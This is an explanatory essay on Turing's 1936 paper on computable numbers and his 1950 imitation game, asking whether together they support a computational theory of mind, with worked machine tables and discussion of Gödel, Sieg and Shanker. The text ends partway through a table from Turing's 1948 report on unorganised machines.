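# Do Turing's universal machine and imitation game together support a computational account of mind?

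## What are the two papers, and what is a computational account of mind?

According to a computational account of mind, mental processes such as reasoning, perceiving and deciding are computations, and these computations explain what people can do. Philosophers call this view the computational theory of mind, or computationalism. Rescorla (2015) writes in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that it was the orthodox view in cognitive science for many years, but that it has since faced challenges from several rival theories. Not all supporters apply it to all of mental life, and much of their work goes into explaining what it means for a brain to compute.

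Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from two papers by the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). In 1936 he gave an exact definition of computation and described a single machine that could carry out every computation. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a guessing game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human being over a typewritten link. Combining the two ideas suggests two conclusions, each of which needs its own argument. If one machine can compute whatever is computable, and if a computer can talk like a person, then perhaps a computer can think, and perhaps thinking is itself computation.

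The two papers are fourteen years apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing became a Fellow of King's College, Cambridge, in 1935, spent the war breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and then designed an electronic computer at the National Physical Laboratory in London. In 1948 he moved to Manchester University, which had one of the first electronic computers. The machines in the 1936 paper were purely theoretical, but by 1950 Turing was writing about equipment he used.

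### The decision problem

In 1935, Turing learned of the problem behind the first paper from lectures by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman. The German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed it in 1928 under the name *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. The problem is whether there is a method that can determine, for any formula of first-order logic, whether that formula is provable. First-order logic is a formal language built from words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some". Hilbert and Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected someone to find such a method.

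Anyone who found such a method could have shown that it worked. Proving that no such method exists is harder, because the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet, and this requires an exact definition of a method. Logicians had only an informal idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an "effective" method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps, need only pencil and paper, and require no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Before electronic machines, thousands of people in offices and observatories did this kind of work for a living, and "computer" in 1936 usually meant one of them. This report calls them "human computers" to distinguish them from modern computers.

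### A machine that prints 0 1 0 1

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the informal idea of computation with an imaginary device, which logicians soon named the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which is either blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A finite table lists what happens in each case. The definition adds only that the tape never runs out and that there is no limit on time.

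Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 by turns for ever. In the notation that he used later in the paper, its table has four lines:

| State | Scanned square | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | nothing | right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | nothing | right | q1 |

The machine starts in state q1 on an empty tape. It reads a blank, prints 0, moves one square to the right and enters q2. In q2 it leaves the square blank, moves right and enters q3. In q3 it prints 1, moves right and enters q4. In q4 it leaves the square blank, moves right and returns to q1 to repeat the cycle. After the first four steps, the tape holds a 0, a blank, a 1 and a blank.

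This machine only ever scans blank squares, so only its state can determine whether it prints a 0 or a 1 next. A state is therefore a kind of memory, and the only memory the machine has apart from the marks on its tape.

The machine leaves gaps because Turing kept every other square free for rough notes, which more complicated machines write and erase as they run. This machine needs no notes, and without the gaps two states would be enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* shows with its own table. The machine never stops because Turing was interested in numbers with endless expansions. With a point in front, 010101… is one third in binary. He showed that other machines can print the digits of π or *e* one after another, for as long as they run.

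### How a table becomes data

So far each task needs its own machine. Turing then wrote the tables in symbols, so that they could go on a tape.

The code is simple. State number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* copies of A, so that q1 is DA and q2 is DAA. Symbols work the same way with C: Turing numbered the blank 0, the figure 0 as symbol 1 and the figure 1 as symbol 2, which makes them D, DC and DCC. L, R and N stand for a move to the left, a move to the right and no move. The first line of the table above (in state q1, on a blank, print 0, move right, enter q2) then has five parts:

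| Part of the line | In letters | In digits |
|---|---|---|
| state q1 | DA | 31 |
| blank | D | 3 |
| print 0 | DC | 32 |
| move right | R | 5 |
| enter q2 | DAA | 311 |

The letters are run together as DADDCRDAA, without spaces, because every D marks the start of a new part. To get a number, Turing wrote 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 4 for L, 5 for R and 6 for N, which turns the line into 313325311. A semicolon, written as 7, closes each line, and the whole four-line table becomes a single 47-digit number. Anyone who has that number can work backwards to recover the machine exactly.

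A table in this form is a string of marks like any other, and so a machine can work on it. The universal machine is the Turing machine that Turing designed for the purpose. Its tape begins with the coded table of some other machine. After a dividing mark comes a running record of what that other machine would have on its own tape at each step, with the code for its current state written just before the code for the square it is scanning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the construction stage by stage. In outline, and with a small repair that the logician Emil Post made in 1947, one round goes like this:

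1. The universal machine marks the state and the scanned symbol in the latest entry of the record.
2. It compares them, letter by letter, with the opening of each coded line until it finds a match.
3. It marks the rest of that line, which gives the symbol to print, the move and the next state.
4. It copies out a new entry at the end of the tape with those changes made, and if the line prints a 0 or a 1, it prints that figure as well.

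When the 0 1 0 1 machine starts its run, the record holds DAD, which stands for state q1 in front of a blank. The line DADDCRDAA matches because it begins with DAD, and the rest of it is DC, R and DAA. The new entry is therefore DCDAAD, which stands for a 0 on the first square, then state q2 in front of a fresh blank. On the next round DAAD matches the second line of the table, and the process continues without end. Every step consists of finding, comparing, marking or copying letters, and none requires understanding what the letters mean.

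The universal machine has a fixed, finite table, but it can simulate machines with far more states than it has because it stores the simulated machine's state on the tape as a row of letters. Changing the code at the start of the tape makes it do something else, with no change to the machine. In modern terms, the code is a program and the universal machine is a general-purpose computer, except that its tape is endless. The idea that programs are data goes back to this construction.

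Turing first used it to settle the decision problem. Since a table can be written as a number, one can ask whether some machine could take any such number and determine whether the machine it describes will go on printing figures forever. Turing proved that no machine can do this in every case, because such a machine would fail when given its own number. He then showed that a solution to the decision problem would provide such a machine, so the problem has no solution. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same answer a few months earlier by a different method.

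### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing proved only that no Turing machine solves the decision problem. To conclude that no method solves it, one also needs the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can work out whatever a human computer can work out by a step-by-step method. The name also covers Church's version, which used a different definition that turned out to pick out the same functions.

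The converse is easy to show. A person with pencil and paper can follow any machine table by hand, so whatever a Turing machine can compute, a human computer can in principle compute. The thesis itself is harder to establish because it relates a mathematically exact notion ("a Turing machine can work it out") to an informal one ("there is a method that a person could follow"). Turing wrote that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His own main argument was an analysis of what a person does when calculating. In 1954 he placed the thesis "between a theorem and a definition".

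Stephen Kleene, who gave the thesis its name, thought the vagueness of "method" prevented a proof of it. Elliott Mendelson, another logician, replied that the easy converse contains the same vague word, yet everybody accepts its proof. Mendelson seems to be right about this. The difficulty is that any proof must start from some list of what human calculation involves, and somebody has to justify that list. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof from four axioms in 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proof of this kind convinces only a reader who already accepts that the axioms capture effective calculation, which is a second unproved thesis much like the first. Saul Kripke's 2013 argument needs a comparable assumption, that first-order logic can express every step of a mathematical argument.

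The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is nonetheless very good. Mathematicians have offered many definitions of computability, some of them very different, and all of them pick out the same functions. Nobody has found a method that a person could follow but a Turing machine could not. One can still worry, as the logician Georg Kreisel did, that the definitions might share a mistake. There is a loose precedent from the 1920s, when one might have hoped that a narrower class, the "primitive recursive" functions, contained everything calculable. Ackermann then described a function outside that class that a person can calculate by rule. But that hope lasted only a few years, and the Church–Turing thesis has stood for ninety.

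For a theory of mind, the scope of the thesis matters more than its certainty. The thesis is about people following explicit rules on paper. Most of what people do with their minds, such as recognising a friend in a crowd or seeing the point of a joke, does not seem to work that way, and the thesis by itself leaves open whether a Turing machine could do it. The thesis is also much weaker than the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can compute. That claim needs support from physics, and Turing did not argue for it in 1936.

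### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He wrote that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

All the players in the first version of the game are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator of either sex (C) sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer and may lie. If asked about the length of his hair, he might say that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman can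 insist that she is the real woman, but this helps little because the man can type the same thing.

A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as before. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34,957 to 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but slow and sometimes incorrect arithmetic would help a machine pass for human.

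The paper is slightly inconsistent about who plays whom. In the first wording, the machine replaces a man who was posing as a woman, which might mean that the machine should pose as a woman too. A few pages later, a man takes the part of B, and Turing assumed throughout that the machine's best plan is to answer as a man naturally would. Most later writers use a simpler version, which they usually call the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and must say which is the human.

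Turing allowed only digital computers to play the machine's part in the game, and explained them as machines meant to do whatever a human computer could do by following fixed rules. He then used the idea of universality from the first paper. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any "discrete-state machine", his term for a machine that jumps between clearly distinct states. The question about imaginable machines therefore becomes a question about finding the right program for one machine. The meaning of "imitate" changes slightly, though. The universal machine of 1936 reproduces another machine's working step by step, while a player in the game only has to produce the right sort of answers, by whatever means.

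Turing also believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine. They would mislead interrogators in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten if the interrogators guessed at random.

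People often quote those figures as the pass mark, probably mistakenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test from the prediction and treats the percentage and time limit as adjustable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports disagreement over how to score the game. Some accounts do use the forecast, some require the machine to do better than chance, and others compare the interrogator's errors with those in the game between the man and the woman. The last standard fits Turing's original wording best, but it depends on how well men can pass for women, and Turing gave no figure for that. In 1952 he said that success in the unrestricted game was at least a hundred years away. He may have lost a great deal of confidence in two years, but the simpler and more likely explanation is that the 1950 forecast described an intermediate stage.

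### Three claims about computers and minds

Someone who has read both papers might come away believing any of three things, and they are easy to confuse.

- **The simulation claim:** some programmed digital computer could reproduce human conversational behaviour.
- **The sufficiency claim:** running a suitable program is enough for having a mind.
- **The explanation claim:** computations carried out in the brain explain human mental capacities.

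Only the last is computationalism in the strict sense. The second and third correspond closely to what Chalmers (2012) calls computational sufficiency and computational explanation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*.

A player piano can reproduce a pianist's performance, perhaps so well that a listener in the next room cannot tell the difference, but nobody supposes that it hears the music. Similarly, a computer might carry on a conversation without having a mind. It might also have one, but the conversation alone cannot establish that, so a defender of the sufficiency claim has to explain what the program contributes beyond the right outputs. Chalmers accepts both sufficiency and explanation, but he calls the Turing test "a weak foundation" for them and bases his case on the pattern of causes and effects inside the system.

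A suitable program might be sufficient for a mind without explaining how human minds work, because human brains might produce minds in some other way. Similarly, a quartz circuit is enough to keep time, but it does not explain how a grandfather clock keeps time, because the grandfather clock uses a pendulum. Establishing the explanation claim therefore requires evidence about brains.

The third claim does not entail the second either. A person could accept that computations in the brain explain how people add, plan and parse sentences, and still hold that a mind needs living tissue. The usual comparison is with digestion, since a program can model every stage of it without breaking down any food. Chalmers agrees about digestion but argues that minds are different, because most mental properties depend only on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. This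 is one of the main disagreements in the field, and neither Turing's 1936 paper nor his 1950 paper settles it by itself. The remaining question is which of the three claims the two papers support together.

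## What did the 1936 paper assume about the mind?

The Church–Turing thesis compares machines with people, so Turing used section 9 of the 1936 paper, a few pages long, to describe what a person can do while computing a number. The section mentions states of mind and the limits of memory and eyesight, and some readers have found a theory of mind in it. If they are right, the paper contains part of the case for the explanation claim, but if section 9 only describes how people calculate, that claim needs other support.

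### The limits on a human computer

Turing imagined someone calculating in a child's arithmetic book, writing one symbol in each square. He replaced the page with a single strip of squares, reasoning that calculation never requires a second dimension. Then he listed what the person can do.

The person uses only finitely many kinds of symbol. If there were infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike. Turing made this precise in a footnote, where he treated a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square of fixed size. He measured the difference between two symbols by how much ink had to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other, including any ink brought from a supply outside the square. On this measure, any infinite set of symbols contains pairs as close together as you like. The limit matters little, because people can string symbols together, as in 17. But nobody can take in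 a very long string at a glance. Turing's example was two long rows of nines, one of them a digit longer than the other.

Turing limited the states of mind to a finite number for a similar reason. If there were infinitely many, he wrote, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. He thought that this limit also made little difference to computation, since a person can write more on the paper instead of keeping something complicated in mind. He limited only the states "which need be taken into account", so the paper leaves open how many states a mind can have.

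Turing assumed a limit, B, on how many squares the person can see at once. To see more, the person has to look again.

Turing next divided the work into steps so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one step, the person may change one symbol on a square already in view, since any larger change is a series of these. Or the person may look at a new square within a fixed number L of squares of one just in view. The distance is limited because the person must recognise the new square immediately, without searching for it.

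One objection is that people also find their place by looking for a mark. Turing accepted this for single marks, because there are only finitely many of them and the theory can include the marked squares among those in view. He did not accept it for long strings of marks, and he called this a fundamental point. Mathematicians number their theorems, and a reader can recognise a number below 1,000 or so at a glance. But if a very long paper contained the words "applying Theorem 157767733443477", the reader would have to compare that number with the theorem's own number figure by figure to be sure of having found the right one, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil to avoid counting any twice. This comparison is a small calculation that a Turing machine can do. The universal machine finds the right line of a coded table in much the same way.

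Turing also assumed that the symbols in view and the person's state of mind together determine what the person does next and which state of mind follows. In the paper, this works more like a definition of the person's job than a claim about people in general, which would be very bold. Turing had earlier described "choice machines", which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to choose how to go on. He said they would suit work with axioms, where several next steps may be open, and then put them aside. The analysis therefore excludes a person who has to decide what to try next.

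### Building the machine state for state

Given these limits, Turing constructed a machine with one internal state for each of the person's states of mind. It scans B squares, the same number the person sees, and can shift its view by up to L squares. Its table lists what the person would do for every combination of state and symbols in view.

Adding two long numbers is a convenient example, though Turing did not use it. Suppose the person writes the sum along a strip, units first, and gives each column three squares: one for the top digit, one for the bottom digit and a blank for the answer. The person sees three squares at a time, so B is 3, and moves on by three squares, so L is also 3. Two states of mind are enough, "carrying nothing" and "carrying one". Someone who is carrying one and sees a 7, a 5 and a blank writes 3 and continues to carry one.

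An ordinary Turing machine sees only one square at a time, so one more stage is necessary. The machine makes up for its narrower view with extra states. For the same column, it moves one square to the right after each of these steps:

| State | Scanned square | Prints | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying one | 7 | 7 | 8 so far |
| 8 so far | 5 | 5 | 13 in all |
| 13 in all | blank | 3 | carrying one |

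This machine has 33 states, not counting any it needs to finish: two for the carry, eleven for the possible totals after one digit (0 to 10), and twenty for the possible totals after both (0 to 19). When the machine prints the 3, the 5 is still on the tape, but the machine is no longer scanning it, so the digit affects what happens next only through the state.

Turing wrote that a machine can "effectively remember" symbols by changing its state. This helps explain why he justified his definitions at the start of the paper by saying that "human memory is necessarily limited", even though the machine's tape has no limit. Modern textbooks often call the tape the machine's memory, which Dresner argues is misleading in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*. The tape stands for paper outside the person, and the finite set of internal states stands for the person's memory. This reading fits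 Turing's text well and explains his remark without adding anything to it.

According to the classical version of computationalism, thinking consists of operations on symbols stored in the head. In the 1936 analysis, as Dresner points out, the symbols are outside the head, on the paper. The states of mind only connect what the person has seen with what the person does next, and are not themselves made of symbols. Anyone who wants to derive the classical theory from section 9 therefore needs a separate argument for placing the symbols inside the head.

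### The note of instructions

A sceptic might still doubt that a machine's internal states can match states of mind. In a French summary of the paper, Turing described a machine's states as arrangements of "levers, wheels, et cetera", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A human state of mind might well be richer than such an arrangement.

Turing gave a second version of the argument that avoids the problem. A human computer can always stop work, forget all about it and come back later if they leave a note explaining how to continue. Turing then imagined someone who does only one step at a sitting. Each note must tell the person how to carry out one step and how to write the next note. In the addition example, a note might read: "You are carrying one. Add it to the next two digits, write down the last figure of the total, and then copy out this note, changing 'one' to 'nothing'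 if the total was below ten."

The note and the symbols on the tape now completely determine how far the calculation has got and what comes next, so the argument no longer needs to refer to states of mind. Turing joined the two into a single string, which he called the "state formula". Each state formula determines the next, and he assumed that a statement in first-order logic can express the rule that leads from one to the next. If so, a machine can write out the whole series.

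The difference between the two versions matters to anyone who reads the paper as psychology. In the first version, "finitely many states of mind" looks like a factual claim about people, which a psychologist might one day refute. The version with the note assumes only that whatever guides the next step can be written down. For calculation by rule this is hardly an assumption, because an effective method is by definition a set of exact instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that rich states of mind would not undermine the first version either. If finitely many states are relevant and the person can see only a limited number of squares, then a finite table covers everything the person might do in each state, however rich the state is, and the machine can store these tables on its tape.

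This makes the argument safer but less informative about minds. The note replaces the state of mind only for the purposes of the sum, so a bored clerk and an anxious one working from the same note count as being in the same state. The argument also doesn't explain how a person reads an instruction and acts on it, which a theory of mind would have to explain.

### How much of the mind does the analysis cover?

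The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing calls the appearance of "mind" in the argument highly significant, but adds that at this stage it was "only a mind following a rule". The human computer in section 9 of the 1936 paper never chooses a method, doubts an answer or considers whether the calculation is worth doing.

Turing mentioned a case in which people might go further than any single rule could take them. He described an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, δ, whose *n*th figure is 1 if *n* is the code number of a machine that goes on printing figures for ever, and 0 otherwise. He had already proved that no machine can print δ. Yet he added that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to work out as many of its figures as they liked, though not by a uniform process. After a certain number of figures they would need "an essentially new method". Turing would hardly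 have written this if he believed he had just proved that the mind is a Turing machine.

One well-known defender of the narrow reading, the logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, called the paper "a paradigm of philosophical analysis" and said that section 9 outlines a proof. The section comes close to proving that if human calculation has the features on Turing's list, then a Turing machine can do any calculation that a human computer can. Gandy complained that Turing had dealt "much too briefly" with the change from a page to a strip. Some squares that are directly above or below each other on a page end up far apart on a strip, so it is not totally obvious that short, local steps are still enough.

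Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, calls the human computer a "computor" and reduces Turing's list to two conditions. A computor can immediately recognise only a limited number of arrangements of symbols, and can change only what they immediately recognise. Sieg holds that Turing's reasoning rigorously shows that machines can do everything computors can with symbols on a strip, and later work has extended the result to far more general arrangements. Sieg has also turned the conditions into axioms and proved that any system satisfying them reduces to a Turing machine. Like the other proofs from axioms, this one depends on accepting the axioms, but they are plainly about calculation done by rote, without what Sieg calls "higher cognitive capacities".

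Not everyone agrees that section 9 is specifically about people. In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) argues that Turing emphasized the mechanical nature of the process, not who or what carries it out. Müller cites a 1947 lecture in which Turing described "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes as synonymous. Müller may be right about Turing's intentions, but this reading doesn't help someone looking for a theory of mind, because an account of mechanical processes in general is even further from psychology than an account of clerks.

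### Shanker and Wittgenstein

Stuart Shanker finds much more in the paper. In *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987), he wrote that by 1947 Turing took mechanism about the mind to follow from his own 1936 work. Shanker's book *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (2002) opens with Wittgenstein's attack on "the mechanist terms" in which Turing interpreted his mathematics. According to Dresner, one of the book's main points is that behaviourism had infected Turing's thinking about the mind from 1936 onwards. Behaviourists held that psychology should study stimuli and responses, not inner states.

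There is some evidence for this charge. Turing uses "remember" to mean only that a symbol affects what the machine does later, and he repeatedly uses the word "behaviour". Dresner replies that a strict behaviourist would object to any mention of states of mind, whereas Turing's main argument relies on them. In Dresner's view, Turing wrote about behaviour because calculating is an activity that other people can watch and check.

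Dresner has the stronger argument here, and the 1947 lecture is weak evidence for what Turing meant in 1936. But Shanker is right that reducing a state of mind to what a person will write next gives a very thin idea of it. As a general account of mental states, this reduction would be a substantial philosophical thesis, and later functionalists defended something like it. Turing used the idea only for arithmetic, and the note of instructions shows that he could do without it even there.

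In his notes on the philosophy of psychology, Wittgenstein wrote, "Turing's 'Machines'. These machines are humans who calculate." Dresner takes this to be the point that Gandy and Sieg later made at length, that Turing's machines represent people at work. Shanker uses the remark to begin a case against mechanism. The two uses are compatible. Turing designed his machine to fit the human computer, so the good fit between them is no evidence that the human computer has a machine inside. The remark is too brief to support much more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a full record survives of Wittgenstein's 1939 discussions with Turing about the foundations of mathematics, but that there is no record of the two ever discussing the mind.

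### Gödel's objection

The logician Kurt Gödel admired Turing's definition of computability and thought it correct beyond any doubt. But in 1972 he published three short remarks, the third headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work" (Hodges, 1998, *Turing's philosophical error?*).

Gödel took section 9 to be an argument that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. According to Gödel, Turing had overlooked that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". People come to understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep acquiring new ones. A person may have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind at any moment, but the number might grow without limit while the person carries out a procedure. If there were a systematic way of producing this growth, someone might follow it and compute a function that no Turing machine can.

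His example came from set theory, where mathematicians add stronger and stronger "axioms of infinity" by thinking harder about what a set is. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

Sieg answers that Gödel mistook Turing's aim. Turing was not trying to show in 1936 that the mind can do nothing beyond mechanical procedures, and the passage about δ supports Sieg. Turing did treat the mind as static, but this is right for calculation, because a clerk who rethinks the idea of addition halfway down a column has stopped following the method. Gödel had written in the 1960s that the existence of finite procedures that are not mechanical has "nothing whatsoever to do with" whether Turing's definition is adequate. His objection therefore does not affect the Church–Turing thesis, only attempts to use section 9 as a proof about the whole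 mind.

Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, collects several other replies. Stephen Kleene called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". He argued that an algorithm must be fixed in advance, so that one person can describe it completely to another before the work starts. This is true of algorithms, but Chen thinks, and seems to be right, that it misses Gödel's suggestion that people might have effective procedures of some other kind.

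The logician Hao Wang made what looks like a more damaging point. Even if the number of mental states grows, it might grow in a computable way, and then a single machine that modified itself could keep up with every stage. Turing's second version of the argument already allows for something like this. He set no maximum length for the note of instructions, so there could be endlessly many different notes, but a Turing machine could still produce them all as long as one fixed rule led from each note to the next. Gödel therefore needs a kind of growth that no computable rule describes but that a person can carry out systematically, and he had no worked-out example of it.

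Other commentators have looked for a version of Gödel's objection that is consistent with his praise for Turing. Solomon Feferman suggested that Gödel rejected the argument from states of mind and accepted the one from the note of instructions. Oron Shagrir suggested that Gödel accepted the whole analysis of calculation and rejected only the idea that its limits come from limits on human cognition. Chen finds such divisions artificial, since Turing presented the note of instructions as a modification of his main argument. Judson Webb, who introduced Gödel's note in the collected works, thought that the number of states was a distraction and that their complexity mattered more. Turing had said that a person can always write down more symbols instead of using a more complicated state of mind. This is clearly true of carrying a one, but it is much less clear that writing down more symbols could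 replace an understanding of what a set is. Turing gave no reason in Section 9 to think it could, and he did not need to, because a human computer can work without that kind of understanding.

In a version of the note that Wang published in 1974, Gödel named two extra assumptions that would make the argument valid for the mind as a whole: that there is no mind separate from matter, and that the brain "functions basically like a digital computer". As Chen reports, Gödel thought the assumption about the brain very likely true. He rejected the one about matter as a prejudice of the time, and even expected science to disprove it, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to do what the mind does. Few people now would agree with him on this. But he was right that the argument needs extra assumptions of this sort, and the one about the brain is already very close to the explanation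 claim. Section 9 therefore supports that claim only if the reader already assumes most of it.

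## Did Turing join the two ideas into one programme?

By the late 1940s Turing believed something close to the assumption about the brain that Gödel thought the argument needed. He reached this view in stages, through a doctoral thesis, an engineering report, a lecture and an essay that he never published. Most of these texts are in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. The imitation game came after them, which matters if we read the papers of 1936 and 1950 as two halves of one argument.

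### Intuition, ingenuity and the oracle

Turing wrote the thesis at Princeton under Church and published it in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. It starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed how to write down, for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and has axioms a machine could list, a true statement that the system cannot prove. A mathematician can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger system then has another unprovable truth. Turing studied what happens when this process continues through infinitely many stages, which mathematicians number with "ordinals".

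Near the end of the paper, Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists in making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains ...", for instance that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. These judgments are often but not always correct. Ingenuity consists in aiding intuition by arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. In a formal system, the rules fix which steps are allowed, and the mathematician uses ingenuity to choose the useful ones.

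Turing thought that people could in principle do without ingenuity. A machine can list every theorem of a formal system, so someone with unlimited time could search the list for the one they want. In a letter to Newman from about 1940, he imagined a person plodding through all possible formulae in search of one with a certain property. A bystander writes down a formula and says "try that". It doesn't matter how the bystander thought of it, because a routine calculation confirms that it has the property.

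Intuition was harder to remove. Some people had hoped to replace every intuitive judgment with a finite list of rules, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem ended that hope. In Turing's endless series of systems, someone still has to recognise that certain formulae stand for ordinals, and no machine can do this in every case. Turing told Newman that mathematicians need many methods of checking proofs because no single system covers them all.

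The same paper describes the "oracle" in about a page. Turing supposed that he had some unspecified means of answering "number-theoretic" questions, which are, roughly, questions about whether for every whole number *m* there is a number *n* that makes a given calculation come out as zero. An oracle machine has an ordinary table except for one special state. When the machine enters that state, the oracle answers a question about a formula on the tape, and the answer determines which of two states comes next. Turing added only that the oracle "cannot be a machine". He then adapted his 1936 proof to show that some problems are too hard for any oracle machine, such as working out, for every oracle machine, whether it will go on printing figures for ever.

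Turing did not mention minds when he defined the oracle, and his discussion of the two faculties comes some 35 pages later in Copeland's edition. Newman wrote in 1955 that the oracle resembles a mathematician having an idea, which suggests that it models intuition. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges finds it much too powerful for that, because it can determine at once whether any given Turing machine will print for ever, which no person can do. Hodges suggests that Newman's remark better fits another oracle, which Turing introduced later in the paper and which only recognises formulae for ordinals.

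### A machine that makes mistakes

After the war, Turing designed the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) for the National Physical Laboratory. His design report, which the laboratory's executive committee received in February 1946, is mostly about circuits and programs but includes a few lines about chess. Turing wrote that the ACE could easily play chess, but rather badly, because chess requires intelligence and he was treating the machine as having none. He added that one might make it display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and that it could then probably play very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had been discussing mechanical chess with colleagues at Bletchley Park since 1941.

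In a letter from about the same time, Turing told the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in the practical uses of the ACE. The brain might work by growing new connections between nerve cells, which the ACE could not do. But the ACE was a practical version of the universal machine, so it could store a description of a growing brain and update the description while its own wiring stayed the same. Turing advised Ashby to use the ACE for experiments instead of building a special machine.

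In this letter Turing did apply universality to the brain. The step is sound if a machine table can describe the brain closely enough, which he takes for granted. Even then, it shows only that a computer could model a brain, not that brains work by computing.

In February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. He first described the machine as a rule-follower that could do any job a human computer could, in about one ten-thousandth of the time. Towards the end he asked whether such machines can only do what their programmers have thought out in advance. He imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions until nobody would recognise them, yet still do worthwhile work. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a teacher and added much more, and felt that "one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

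This explains why Turing did not think winning at chess by fixed rules was very significant, though Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him of winning games that way. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". He also asked for "fair play" for machines, arguing that since human mathematicians have long training and make blunders, nobody should expect an untrained machine to be clever or an intelligent one to be infallible. He thought the main obstacle was memory. The ACE's main store would hold about 200,000 binary digits, which he compared to a minnow's memory, and he guessed that the human brain held about ten thousand million. He hoped to make real progress with a few million, particularly if the machine was limited to something like chess.

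Digital machines have to keep their steps distinct, and the ACE would use a clock for this. In an aside in the lecture, Turing remarked that all other digital computing machines he knew of did the same, "except for human and other brains". He was counting brains as digital computers, but gave no argument for it. A year later he more cautiously classed the brain as probably continuous, meaning that it changes smoothly instead of jumping between separate states. But he added that it was very similar to many discrete machines, and that brains could have been made truly discrete "without any change in their essential properties". He offered little evidence for this bold claim about biology.

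### Training an unorganised machine

Turing spent the year from autumn 1947 on leave in Cambridge. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, explained that the ACE so far matched the lower parts of the brain and that Turing wanted to see what a machine could do for the higher ones. Turing's leave led to his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay", and it was not published until 1968.

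In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing divided intelligence into discipline and initiative. Discipline is the ability to carry out instructions, and its most extreme form is found in a universal machine, or in a person with paper, pencil and eraser who follows instructions exactly. Initiative is whatever else intelligence needs. Turing admitted that he had no better definition, and set out to discover what initiative is in people and copy it in machines.

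One way was to start with a disciplined computer and gradually let it make more choices. The other was to start with a machine that had no particular purpose and train it. Turing called the second kind "unorganised machines". The simplest is a set of identical units wired together at random. Each unit is either 0 or 1 and takes its inputs from two units. If both inputs were 1 at the last moment, the unit becomes 0, and otherwise it becomes 1. Turing gave an example with five units:

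| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

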